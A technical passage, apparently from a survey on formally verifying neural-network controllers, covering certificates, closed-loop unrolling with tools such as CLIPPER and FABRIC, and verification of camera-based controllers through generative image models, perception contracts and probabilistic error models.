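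These networks are tiny compared with the image classifiers in the same competition, some of which have millions of parameters. But a certificate, like a derived property, has to hold throughout a region. Kaulen and colleagues also report an improvement in the verifier α,β-CROWN that can cut the running time for neural Lyapunov functions by more than half. Under the 2025 rules, the time limits for a benchmark's instances could total at most six hours.

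The cersyve certificates come from *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024). The value function gives the worst future constraint violation from each state, so its sign separates safe states from unsafe ones. The method trains a network to approximate this function, trains it further on states where it fails, then uses a verifier to find any remaining failures and trains on those too. The method produced verified functions for all nine tasks. One technique encourages each neuron to stay either active or inactive, which makes verification faster. Another enlarges the region that the certificate marks as safe, because a valid certificate for a very small region would be of little use.

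*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) also alternates between training and verification. Its verifier searches for states and times at which the learned function's error exceeds a fixed limit. If it finds any, the network is trained further. Once none exist, the limit can be used to calculate one set that provably contains the true backward reachable set and another that lies inside it.

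In LSNC-ReLU, the plant is a small ReLU network trained to imitate the quadrotor's equations, so that the file contains no sines or cosines. A proof would cover the original equations only if the query also allowed for the largest difference between the network and the equations. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* likewise states that verification must include the error of learned plant models before the method is ready for real tasks.

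The alternative is to put the exact equations in the file and use a verifier that accepts them. A VNN-COMP benchmark on electric power grids does this for a problem without time steps. A network predicts how to operate the grid, and added layers use sines and cosines to calculate how much the prediction violates physical constraints, such as the balance of power at each node. The designers put these calculations in layers because VNN-LIB cannot express sines and cosines.

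### Unrolling the closed loop

Unrolling, which requires no certificate, connects T copies of the composite in a chain, with the output of each copy feeding the input of the next. The chain takes the starting state x(0) and the disturbances for all T steps, and outputs x(1) through x(T). The avoid property becomes the postcondition that no x(t) is in the unsafe set A(t). For a controller with 500 neurons and a horizon of 50 steps, the chain contains 25,000 neurons and 50 copies of the plant.

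Analysing the whole chain is more precise than analysing one step at a time. Suppose a plant with two state variables rotates its state by 45 degrees per step around the origin, and both variables start between −1 and 1. After one step the corner (1, 1) is at (0, 1.41), so the smallest upright box around the rotated square extends to ±1.41. If a tool keeps only this box and rotates it again, the next box extends to ±2, although the true set is the original square again. After eight steps the box extends to ±16. A tool that expresses x(8) directly in terms of x(0) avoids this error.

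The other difficulty is that equations of motion are often nonlinear, while fast network verifiers work with linear bounds. For example, when x is between 0 and 1, x² lies between x − 0.25 and x, which are 0.25 apart. If the tool splits the range at 0.5, it can use bounds of 0.5x − 0.0625 and 0.5x on the lower half, and 1.5x − 0.5625 and 1.5x − 0.5 on the upper half. This reduces the gap to 0.0625, but the tool has to check two cases.

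### CLIPPER

CLIPPER, which Akinwande and colleagues published in September 2026, applies the methods of network verifiers such as α,β-CROWN to the unrolled loop. It works as follows:

1. It calculates values of each nonlinear term on a grid of states, with error bounds that are valid between the grid points. From these it derives one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound for the term.
2. It passes these bounds and similar ones for the neurons through the chain. By default it keeps only a box after each step. Where the boxes are too large for a proof, it expresses the bounds in terms of the starting state and the disturbances.
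3. If the proof still fails and there is no counterexample, it splits the problem into two cases and starts again on each. A split can divide the range of a state variable at any step, or fix whether a neuron is active.

Splitting a state in the middle of the trajectory has no equivalent in the analysis of a network alone. In a test with 96 pieces on two benchmarks, such splits made the final reachable sets 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller in volume than splitting only the starting set did, but the running times were 25% and 15% longer.

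Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on the 12 instances of the 2025 ARCH-COMP suite. The requirement appears to hold in eight of them:

| Benchmark | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 60.4 s | 12 s |
| TORA, stay in range | 4 | 20 | 0.7 s | 2 s | 562 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 s | 13.3 s | 3,941 s |
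| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | no proof | not supported |
| Navigation, standard network | 4 | 30 | 865.1 s | 265.1 s | not supported |
| Navigation, robust network | 4 | 30 | 105.5 s | 7.4 s | not supported |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | no proof | no proof | not supported |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | no proof | no proof | not supported |

OvertPoly, an earlier tool by some of the same researchers, turns the unrolled loop into a mixed-integer linear program. This is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The whole-number variables record which linear piece applies and which neurons are active. CLIPPER was between 24 and 800 times faster than OvertPoly on the three benchmarks in the table that both can handle.

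CLIPPER's lead over CORA is smaller. CLIPPER proved six requirements and CORA five, and CORA was 3 to 14 times faster on the unicycle and the two navigation instances. Akinwande and colleagues think CORA was faster there because the reachable sets rotate when the vehicle turns, which suits CORA's more flexible shapes better than CLIPPER's boxes. They say CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 instances, but in four of those the requirement appears to be false, and CLIPPER only had to compute reachable sets. For the quadrotor and the docking spacecraft, the evidence that the requirement holds is that random sampling found no violation.

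CLIPPER did not split any neurons in these tests. It selects splits by how much they are likely to tighten the final bound, and most of the error came from the plant. In the first pass over the unicycle, only 7 of the controller's 500 neurons could be either active or inactive. For small controllers, the equations of motion may therefore be harder to analyse than the network. Neuron splitting is meant for larger controllers, and these tests show little about its usefulness there.

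### Time steps that change the specification

The ARCH-COMP benchmarks are in continuous time. Following guidance from the organisers, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the differential equations with Euler steps and adapted the competing tools to the discrete-time version. The disturbance sets do not include the error from the Euler steps, so CLIPPER's proofs do not apply to the original plants.

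Using Euler steps can change whether a requirement holds. Three tools proved the pendulum requirement in the 2026 competition, but sampling found trajectories that violate it in the version with Euler steps. An Euler step moves the pendulum with the velocity it had at the start of the step, so a pendulum accelerating towards the permitted range arrives slightly late and may miss the 0.5-second deadline. CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved the quadrotor requirement in the competition, but neither could prove it for the Euler version.

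The effect is much larger for TORA, a cart on a spring with a rotating weight that the network controls. *Learning Approximate Forward Reachable Sets Using Separating Kernels* (2020) gives the continuous equations:

x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = −x₁ + 0.1 sin(x₃), x₃′ = x₄, x₄′ = u

x₁ and x₂ are the cart's position and velocity, and x₃ and x₄ are the weight's angle and angular velocity. Without the sine term, the cart would move back and forth forever with √(x₁² + x₂²) constant. An Euler step of length δ instead multiplies this quantity by √(1 + δ²), increasing it by 0.5% for δ = 0.1, 12% for δ = 0.5 and 41% for δ = 1.

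For the TORA instance that CLIPPER proved, Akinwande and colleagues give a step length of 1 and require all four variables to stay between −2 and 2. With these values, x₁ is below −2.4 after three steps from every permitted starting state. The controller cannot prevent this, because its first action takes four steps to affect x₁. In continuous time, √(x₁² + x₂²) would be at most 1.29 after three seconds. The requirement is false for the step length in the paper, so the reported proof must use a different one. If that step is shorter and the number of steps is still 20, the proof covers less than 20 seconds.

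Two other TORA instances, for which the paper gives a step length of 0.5, require the cart to reach a goal region. By the same kind of calculation, the growing swing carries the cart past that region whatever the controller does. The paper lists both requirements as false, but this may be due to the Euler steps rather than the networks.

### FABRIC

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (March 2026) shortens the forward chain by dividing the horizon into F forward steps from the starting states and B backward steps from the unsafe or goal states. For an avoid property, it over-approximates the set of states from which the plant may reach an unsafe state. The forward set after F steps must not overlap this set, and the forward sets along the way must not contain unsafe states. For a goal, it under-approximates the set of states from which the plant is certain to reach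 the goal, and the forward set after F steps must lie inside this under-approximation.

Suppose the plant follows x⁺ = 0.7x, starts between −1 and 1, and must be within 0.2 of zero after five steps. Computing three steps forward from the starting set gives |x| ≤ 0.343. Computing two steps backward from the goal gives |x| ≤ 0.2/0.49 ≈ 0.408. The first set lies inside the second, so the plant reaches the goal.

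FABRIC encodes the network and linear enclosures of the plant as a mixed-integer program, with both the current and the next state as variables. It requires the next state to be in the target set, then finds the smallest and largest values of each current state variable, which define a box. Linear bounds are tighter on a smaller region, so FABRIC repeats the calculation inside the box until it stops shrinking much. On the attitude benchmark, the final box was more than 2,900 times smaller in volume than the one from HyBReach-MILP, an earlier tool. When the target set is a goal, FABRIC samples states in the box, keeps those that lead to the goal, fits a smaller box among them and checks it with a forward analysis.

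The medium-sized networks gave these running times:

| Benchmark | Forward + backward steps | Forward analysis only | FABRIC, goal | FABRIC, avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 15 + 5 | 2.2 s | 10.1 s | 6.6 s |
| Unicycle | 47 + 3 | 1,158 s | 261 s | 260 s |
| Attitude control | 8 + 2 | 5,823 s | 7,350 s | 3,459 s |

A single forward analysis checks both properties, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each, so the forward analysis time should be compared with the sum of FABRIC's two times. By that measure, FABRIC was 2.2 times faster on the unicycle and 3.7 times faster with a network twice as large. It took almost twice as long as forward analysis on attitude control and more than seven times as long on TORA.

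These benchmarks share their names with those in ARCH-COMP but have retrained networks and different requirements. In the competition, the unicycle has to stop near the origin, whereas in FABRIC's version a small area around the origin is unsafe and the goal is elsewhere. In FABRIC's version of TORA, no controller could reach the goal in the 2 seconds allowed, because the cart starts by moving away from it and cannot return in time. The running times still usefully compare two methods on the same calculation, but they don't show that the TORA controller meets its goal.

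### Certificates compared with unrolling

A certificate covers unlimited time, and its query contains only one copy of the network and the plant. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* describes finding the certificate function as often challenging in practice, and the verified examples in cersyve have at most six state variables. Unrolling needs only the equations and the network, but the chain and the errors in the bounds grow with the horizon. The 50 steps of the unicycle benchmark cover only 10 seconds of driving.

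A safety proof that covers T steps can sometimes be extended to unlimited time. If the unsafe set never changes and every state after T steps lies inside the original starting set, the same proof applies to the next T steps, and so on indefinitely. In the example with x⁺ = 0.7x, the states are already inside the starting set after one step. This is less likely for a car that drives from a starting area to a goal.

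Both methods include the plant in the query, so a change to either the plant or the network requires a new proof. With the method of the previous section, the proof about the plant still holds when only the network changes. For a controller that engineers retrain every week, reusing that proof may matter more than how long any single proof takes to run.

The two methods also differ in what an engineer learns from a failed proof. A counterexample from an unrolled loop is a starting state with a list of disturbances, and simulating the model with these shows the whole path to the unsafe state. If the tool finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, its bounds are too loose, and more splits may help. A counterexample to a certificate is a single state from which one step breaks a condition, and the plant may never enter that state. The engineer can use it to retrain the certificate, but if retraining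 keeps failing, the counterexamples alone do not show whether the controller is unsafe or the certificate network is too small to represent a valid certificate.

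## When the network sees the plant through a camera

An aircraft taxiing down a runway must stay within 10 m of the centre line. If p is its sideways distance from the line in metres, the unsafe set is |p| > 10. The network that steers the aircraft receives only a greyscale image of 8 × 16 pixels, which is 128 numbers between 0 and 1. To check how the network steers at p = 8, a verifier needs a precondition that describes every image the camera can record there. As with the car detector in the first section, nobody has a formula for this set of images.

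The loop equations are missing h, the function from the plant state to the network's input. For a camera, h also depends on conditions outside the plant state, such as lighting, weather, skid marks and how far along the runway the aircraft is, so one plant state can produce many images.

A precondition that allows every pixel any value from 0 to 1 includes every image the camera can produce. But Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020) found in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* that verification then always ends in counterexamples that experts reject, such as images without any texture. Small balls around recorded images cover sensor noise but not a change of lighting, which alters every pixel. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) argue in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* that bounds on pixel changes don't account for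 the fact that many real effects vary in only a few dimensions.

### A learned image generator inside the loop

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, replaced the camera with a second neural network. (Sydney Katz led this work, and Guy Katz led the work on Reluplex.) This generator, G, produces an image from the aircraft's position, its heading, and two extra numbers, z₁ and z₂. G and the controller together form a single network that existing tools can analyse, with four inputs that each have a known range.

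To train the generator, the researchers recorded 10,000 images in a flight simulator, at random positions up to 11 m from the centre line and headings up to 30 degrees off. A third network learned to tell generated images from recorded ones, and the generator learned to produce images that this network would classify as recorded. The extra inputs account for differences between images taken at the same position and heading, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. Verifiers work best on simple networks, so the researchers then trained a smaller generator, with four hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons, to imitate the original one. They also simplified the images. The originals were colour images of 200 × 360 pixels, or 216,000 numbers each, according to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024).

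The closed-loop analysis uses the cell-by-cell method of Julian and Kochenderfer, with 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier finds the smallest and largest steering angles over all states in the cell and all values of z₁ and z₂. If the aircraft starts on the runway and points within 10 degrees of straight ahead, the reachable set shrinks to a small region around the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. A separate analysis proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from most starting cells. It was inconclusive for cells where the aircraft starts near the edge with its nose pointing outwards and probably has no time to turn back.

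These proofs assume that the generator can produce every image the camera will record. Katz and colleagues tested this by finding the closest generated image to each training image. For the generator they used, even the worst match differed only by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. But all the images came from the same 200 m of one runway, so the test provides no evidence about rain or another airport. They also narrowed the range of z₁ and z₂ from ±1 to ±0.8, because extreme values often gave flawed images. This barely affected the match with the training images, but the proofs no longer cover the excluded images.

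Ordinary robustness could help extend a proof about generated images to recorded ones. Suppose every camera image is within a distance r of a generated image for the same state, and the steering angle changes by at most L·r over that distance. If the verifier widens each range of steering angles by L·r, the proof also covers the camera images. Someone would still have to justify r for images that nobody has recorded. Katz and colleagues propose, as future work, combining generated variation with pixel noise.

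### Complete results for an imperfect camera model

A harder test is emergency braking. A car approaches a stationary obstacle from up to 60 m away at up to 30 m/s. A perception network estimates the distance from an image of 32 × 32 pixels, and a controller sets the brakes 20 times a second. Cai and colleagues divided the starting states into 10,000 cells and used a generator for the images. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, returned to the problem with a combination of simulation, forward analysis and backward analysis:

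| Image model | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale generator, 2024 method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale generator, 2026 method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| New colour model, 2026 method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Most of the unsafe cells would be unsafe with any controller. Full braking decelerates the car at 7.93 m/s², so it needs about 57 m to stop from 30 m/s. In about 32% of the grid's area, the car is already too close to stop in time.

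The new colour model is also a generator, but each of its extra inputs stands for a physical quantity with a stated range, such as the lighting. An engineer can therefore describe the range of conditions that a proof covers, which is impossible with inputs like z₁ and z₂ that have no physical meaning. The analysis lets the physical inputs change at every step, so a proof would cover light that flickers 20 times a second. This guarantee is stronger than necessary for most roads, and it is harder to prove.

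The complete result for the greyscale generator was proved for images that don't look much like the camera's. On a similarity score that is 1 for identical images, the generator scored 0.449 against camera images it had not been trained on. The new models scored 0.713 in greyscale and 0.823 in colour. Akinwande and colleagues took their camera images from a driving simulator, and they acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee connecting either kind of model to the camera itself.

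Better perception can also make verification harder. For the colour images, the researchers replaced the original perception network with a simpler one. With a limit of 10 GPU-hours per network, they verified 120 cells with the simpler network and only 10 with one of the original type and size. The simpler network was less accurate, with an average distance error of 0.384 m compared with 0.166 m for the larger one.

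### Semantic robustness

A generator also makes it possible to measure robustness in scenes instead of pixels. A network is semantically robust if similar scenes, once rendered as images, give similar outputs. If x is the plant state and z the other conditions, the requirement is:

for all scenes (x, z) and (x′, z′): if they are at most ε apart, then ‖N(G(x, z)) − N(G(x′, z′))‖ ≤ δ.

This is the bounded-change property from the section on robustness, applied to the generator and the network together. A verifier that accepts the combined network can therefore check it.

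Two images can be far apart in pixel values even though the camera barely moved between them. Suppose a dark image contains a bright line one pixel wide, and the camera moves sideways until the line shifts by one pixel. The pixels the line leaves and the pixels it moves onto change from one extreme to the other. The largest change in any pixel is then 1, the maximum possible, although the aircraft may have moved only a few centimetres. A ball of radius 1 around the original image would contain every possible image. In a semantic requirement, ε can instead be 10 cm of movement and a small change in brightness.

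Semantic robustness requires a generator, so it also fails to cover images that the generator cannot produce. The generator does not have to be a trained network. Estornell and colleagues build a map from states to images out of geometric transformations and prove that their bounds on its output are sound.

Semantic robustness doesn't imply accuracy either. A network that outputs "on the centre line" for every image is perfectly robust, but it will eventually steer the aircraft off the runway.

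### Perception contracts

In many systems the network only estimates the plant state, and a conventional controller acts on the estimate. A perception contract specifies how wrong the estimate may be. For each state x it gives a set M(x) of acceptable estimates, and it has two conditions:

- **Safety.** If x is in the invariant and the controller receives any estimate in M(x), the next state is also in the invariant.
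- **Conformance.** For every state in the invariant and all conditions in a stated range, the network's actual estimate is in M(x).

The safety condition involves only the plant and the controller, so existing tools can prove it. The conformance condition involves the camera, and *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) checks it only on data because the perception system depends on its environment in complex ways.

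Hsieh, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, show how to derive such a set from the safety requirement. (They call it a safe abstraction.) Their main example is an electric car that must stay in a lane 4 m wide. A network finds the lane markings in an image, software calculates the car's distance from the lane centre and its heading, and a standard formula gives the steering angle. The method has five steps:

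1. Divide the states, up to 1.2 m from the lane centre and 15 degrees off the lane's direction, into 40, 80 or 160 cells.
2. Collect at least 300 simulated images for each cell, and fit a linear formula that predicts the network's average estimate from the true values. This accounts for systematic errors, such as a network that always places the car too far left.
3. Find the smallest distance between this prediction and any estimate that would make the controller violate the invariant. A ball with a slightly smaller radius is the set of acceptable estimates.
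4. Use a program checker to prove that the controller's code preserves the invariant for every estimate in the ball.
5. Run the real network on new simulated images, and count how often its estimate falls inside the ball.

With the finest division, over 90% of the estimates fell inside the ball in several cells, but hardly any did in cells near the lane centre. The invariant requires that the car's tracking error never increase. A car exactly in the centre has no error, so only a perfect estimate would satisfy the invariant there. Hsieh and colleagues consider these failures harmless because the car is where it should be. An invariant that allowed small errors near the centre would avoid them. The researchers found the same pattern for a robot that drives between rows of crops and must stay within 0.228 m of the middle.

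The scores improved when the test images showed only two-lane roads instead of roads with two, four and six lanes. A contract therefore needs to specify its range of conditions as carefully as its error bound. The method assumes that the network's errors on unseen images resemble those in the test. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading a score of 90% as a 90% probability that the car is safe, because they sampled the test states and conditions uniformly and a car on the road doesn't encounter them uniformly. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies contracts to automated landing.

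### From an error bound to a bound on the plant

If a controller has already been proved safe with exact measurements, the Lipschitz condition can extend that proof to imperfect estimates. Let the plant be x(t+1) = F(x(t)) + b·u(t), where the number b is the input gain. The controller receives an estimate that is wrong by at most ε, and its Lipschitz constant is L. Compare the real trajectory with the nominal one, which starts from the same state but uses exact measurements. Two effects determine the distance D between them:

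- The error in the estimate changes the control action by at most Lε, and therefore the next state by at most bLε.
- If the closed loop with exact measurements contracts by a factor c below 1, meaning that any two trajectories get closer by at least this factor at every step, the existing distance D shrinks to at most cD.

Together these give D(t+1) ≤ c·D(t) + bLε. Since D(0) = 0, the distance can never exceed

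bLε · (1 + c + c² + ...) = bLε/(1 − c).

The plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) from the previous section, with the controller u = −0.5x, has b = 1, L = 0.5 and c = 0.7. If ε = 0.06, the bound on the deviation is 0.03 after one step, 0.051 after two and 0.066 after three, and it never exceeds 0.03/0.3 = 0.1. A proof that the nominal trajectory stays within ±0.9 therefore guarantees that the real one stays within ±1.

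This bound is easy to apply but can be very conservative. The barrier function in the previous section proves that the same plant stays within ±1 even if each next state is off by up to 0.3, which is the effect of an estimation error of 0.6. That error is ten times what the deviation bound allows. The deviation bound is useful when someone already has a proof for exact measurements and doesn't want to redo it, or when the car must stay near a planned path.

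A smaller Lipschitz constant doesn't always reduce the deviation, because L also affects c. For the controller u = −Lx on this plant, with L between 0.2 and 1.2, c is 1.2 − L and the bound is Lε/(L − 0.2):

| L | c | Largest deviation for ε = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.075 |

The controller that reacts least to errors in the estimate also corrects them most slowly. If c is 1 or more, the formula gives no bound that holds for all time.

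The remaining problem is to find ε. In *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, Wang, Huang and colleagues divide the estimation error into the error caused by a disturbance of the image and the network's inaccuracy on clean images. Robustness verification can bound only the effect of the disturbance. If the disturbance changes the estimate by at most 0.02 and the estimate from a clean image is wrong by at most 0.04, then ε = 0.06, but a verifier can prove only the 0.02 bound. Wang and colleagues assume that the network is exactly right on clean images, and say that bounding its inaccuracy is generally very challenging.

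The robustness bound also has to be global if the proof covers future driving, because nobody knows which images will arrive. *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (Wang, Huang and Zhu, 2022), by three of the same researchers, made global bounds more practical to compute for larger networks. Like Boetius and Leue's method, it compares two copies of a network, but it also tracks the difference between each pair of corresponding neurons. In a small example where the inputs change by up to 0.1, the output changes by at most 0.2. An approximate analysis that compares the copies only at their inputs and outputs gives a limit of 2.85, while tracking every pair gives 0.275. The method handled networks with more than 5,000 neurons within five hours, while the exact methods could not handle more than 64 neurons in a day.

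### A learned description of the admissible inputs

Some networks output a driving suggestion instead of a state estimate. Cheng and colleagues studied a network from the carmaker Audi that receives a camera image and outputs the next point for the car to drive to and the direction it should face there. One of their requirements was roughly:

If the road in the image bends to the right, the network never suggests steering far to the left.

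The postcondition is a simple inequality, but the precondition depends on what an image shows, so the researchers trained a small second network to recognise when it holds. People label images according to whether the road bends right, and the second network learns to predict the label from the values of neurons near the Audi network's output. The verifier then searches for values of these neurons that the second network classifies as "bends right" and that make the rest of the Audi network suggest steering far left. It can skip the earlier layers, which contain most of the neurons.

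The search needs a range for each neuron. Ranges that cover every possible image are often too wide for a proof, so Cheng and colleagues use the ranges observed in the training data. If a neuron's output was always between −0.1 and 0.6, the proof covers only that range, and a monitor in the car must warn when the output leaves it. In some cases they also had to record the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons, since separate ranges allow many combinations of values that never occur.

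With images from one section of a German motorway, they proved the requirement above. They could not prove that the network never suggests driving straight ahead when the road bends right, and they suspect this is due to a limitation of the network itself. For some other preconditions, such as traffic in the next lane, the second network did little better than random guessing. The last layers of a network that chooses a path may contain no information about other lanes.

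The proof assumes that the second network recognises every right bend in unseen images. The monitor can't detect a missed bend if all the neuron values are within their usual ranges. Cheng and colleagues therefore also consider an imperfect second network. Let γ be the probability that an image shows a right bend that the second network misses. They then claim the property with probability 1 − γ, provided that the Audi network's output was also safe on any bends missed in the training data.

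γ can be small even if the proof covers no right bends. If 1% of all images show a right bend and the second network misses every one of them, γ is only 1%, and the claim would still hold with 99% probability. The share of right bends that the second network misses would be a more useful figure.

Even with a perfect second network, the result is an input-output property, so it does not show that the car stays on the road.

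### Errors without a firm bound

A plant proof based on ε fails if the estimation error has no upper limit. In the example with x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), a single estimate that is wrong by 4 moves the plant from x = 0 to a distance of 2 in one step, well into the unsafe set. Knowing the average error is not enough. TaxiNet, an experimental network from Boeing that guides aircraft along taxiways, has an average position error of 1.185 m, but we can't tell from that average whether its worst error is 2 m or 20 m. Some plants, such as the stable plant with the clipped controller, are safe whatever the sensor measures, but they are exceptions.

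An error limit that usually holds is better, but small probabilities of failure add up over many images. The braking example uses 238 images in 11.9 seconds. If each estimate independently has a 99% chance of being within ε, the chance that all 238 are within it is only about 9%. An estimate outside the limit doesn't necessarily cause a collision, but the proof no longer rules one out. The chance of any estimate falling outside the limit stays below 0.1%, even if the errors are related, if each estimate has at most a 4.2 in a million chance of doing so. Showing this by testing, with 95% confidence, takes about 700,000 independent and representative images with no failures.

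The alternative is to include the probabilities in the model. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this for TaxiNet. They divided the aircraft's position and heading into a few classes and ran the network on 11,108 labelled images. For the heading, the results were:

| True class | Estimated as 0 | Estimated as 1 | Estimated as 2 |
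|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| 2 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

These percentages replace both the camera and the network. At each step, the model draws an estimate at random from the row for the true class, the controller acts on it, and the aircraft moves. A probabilistic model checker then computes the probability that the aircraft ever gets more than 8 m from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it. The network's size does not affect this calculation.

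The 0% in the table comes from 2,101 images. If the true rate were 0.14%, that many images would still have a 5% chance of containing no such error. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also calculate confidence intervals for the final probability. These account for the limited number of images but assume that the images are representative and that conditions don't change over time.

The model also draws the error at each step independently, while real errors often persist. For an aircraft that remains in class 2, the model gives a probability of 0.377⁵, or about 0.8%, that the network estimates class 0 five times in a row. If the errors come from a low sun that stays in view, the true probability could be close to 37.7%.

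*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) addresses part of this problem. It divides the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and builds a separate probability model for each. For comparison, it analyses a pooled model in which the lighting is random at each step. Suppose the network is wrong on 40% of dark images and never on bright ones, and half of all trips are in the dark. The pooled model has an error rate of 20% and gives a probability of 0.032% for five errors in a row. With separate models, the probability is 1% in the dark and 0.5% overall, which is 16 times the pooled result. Lighting is only one cause of persistent errors, and a dirty lens would need its own set of images.
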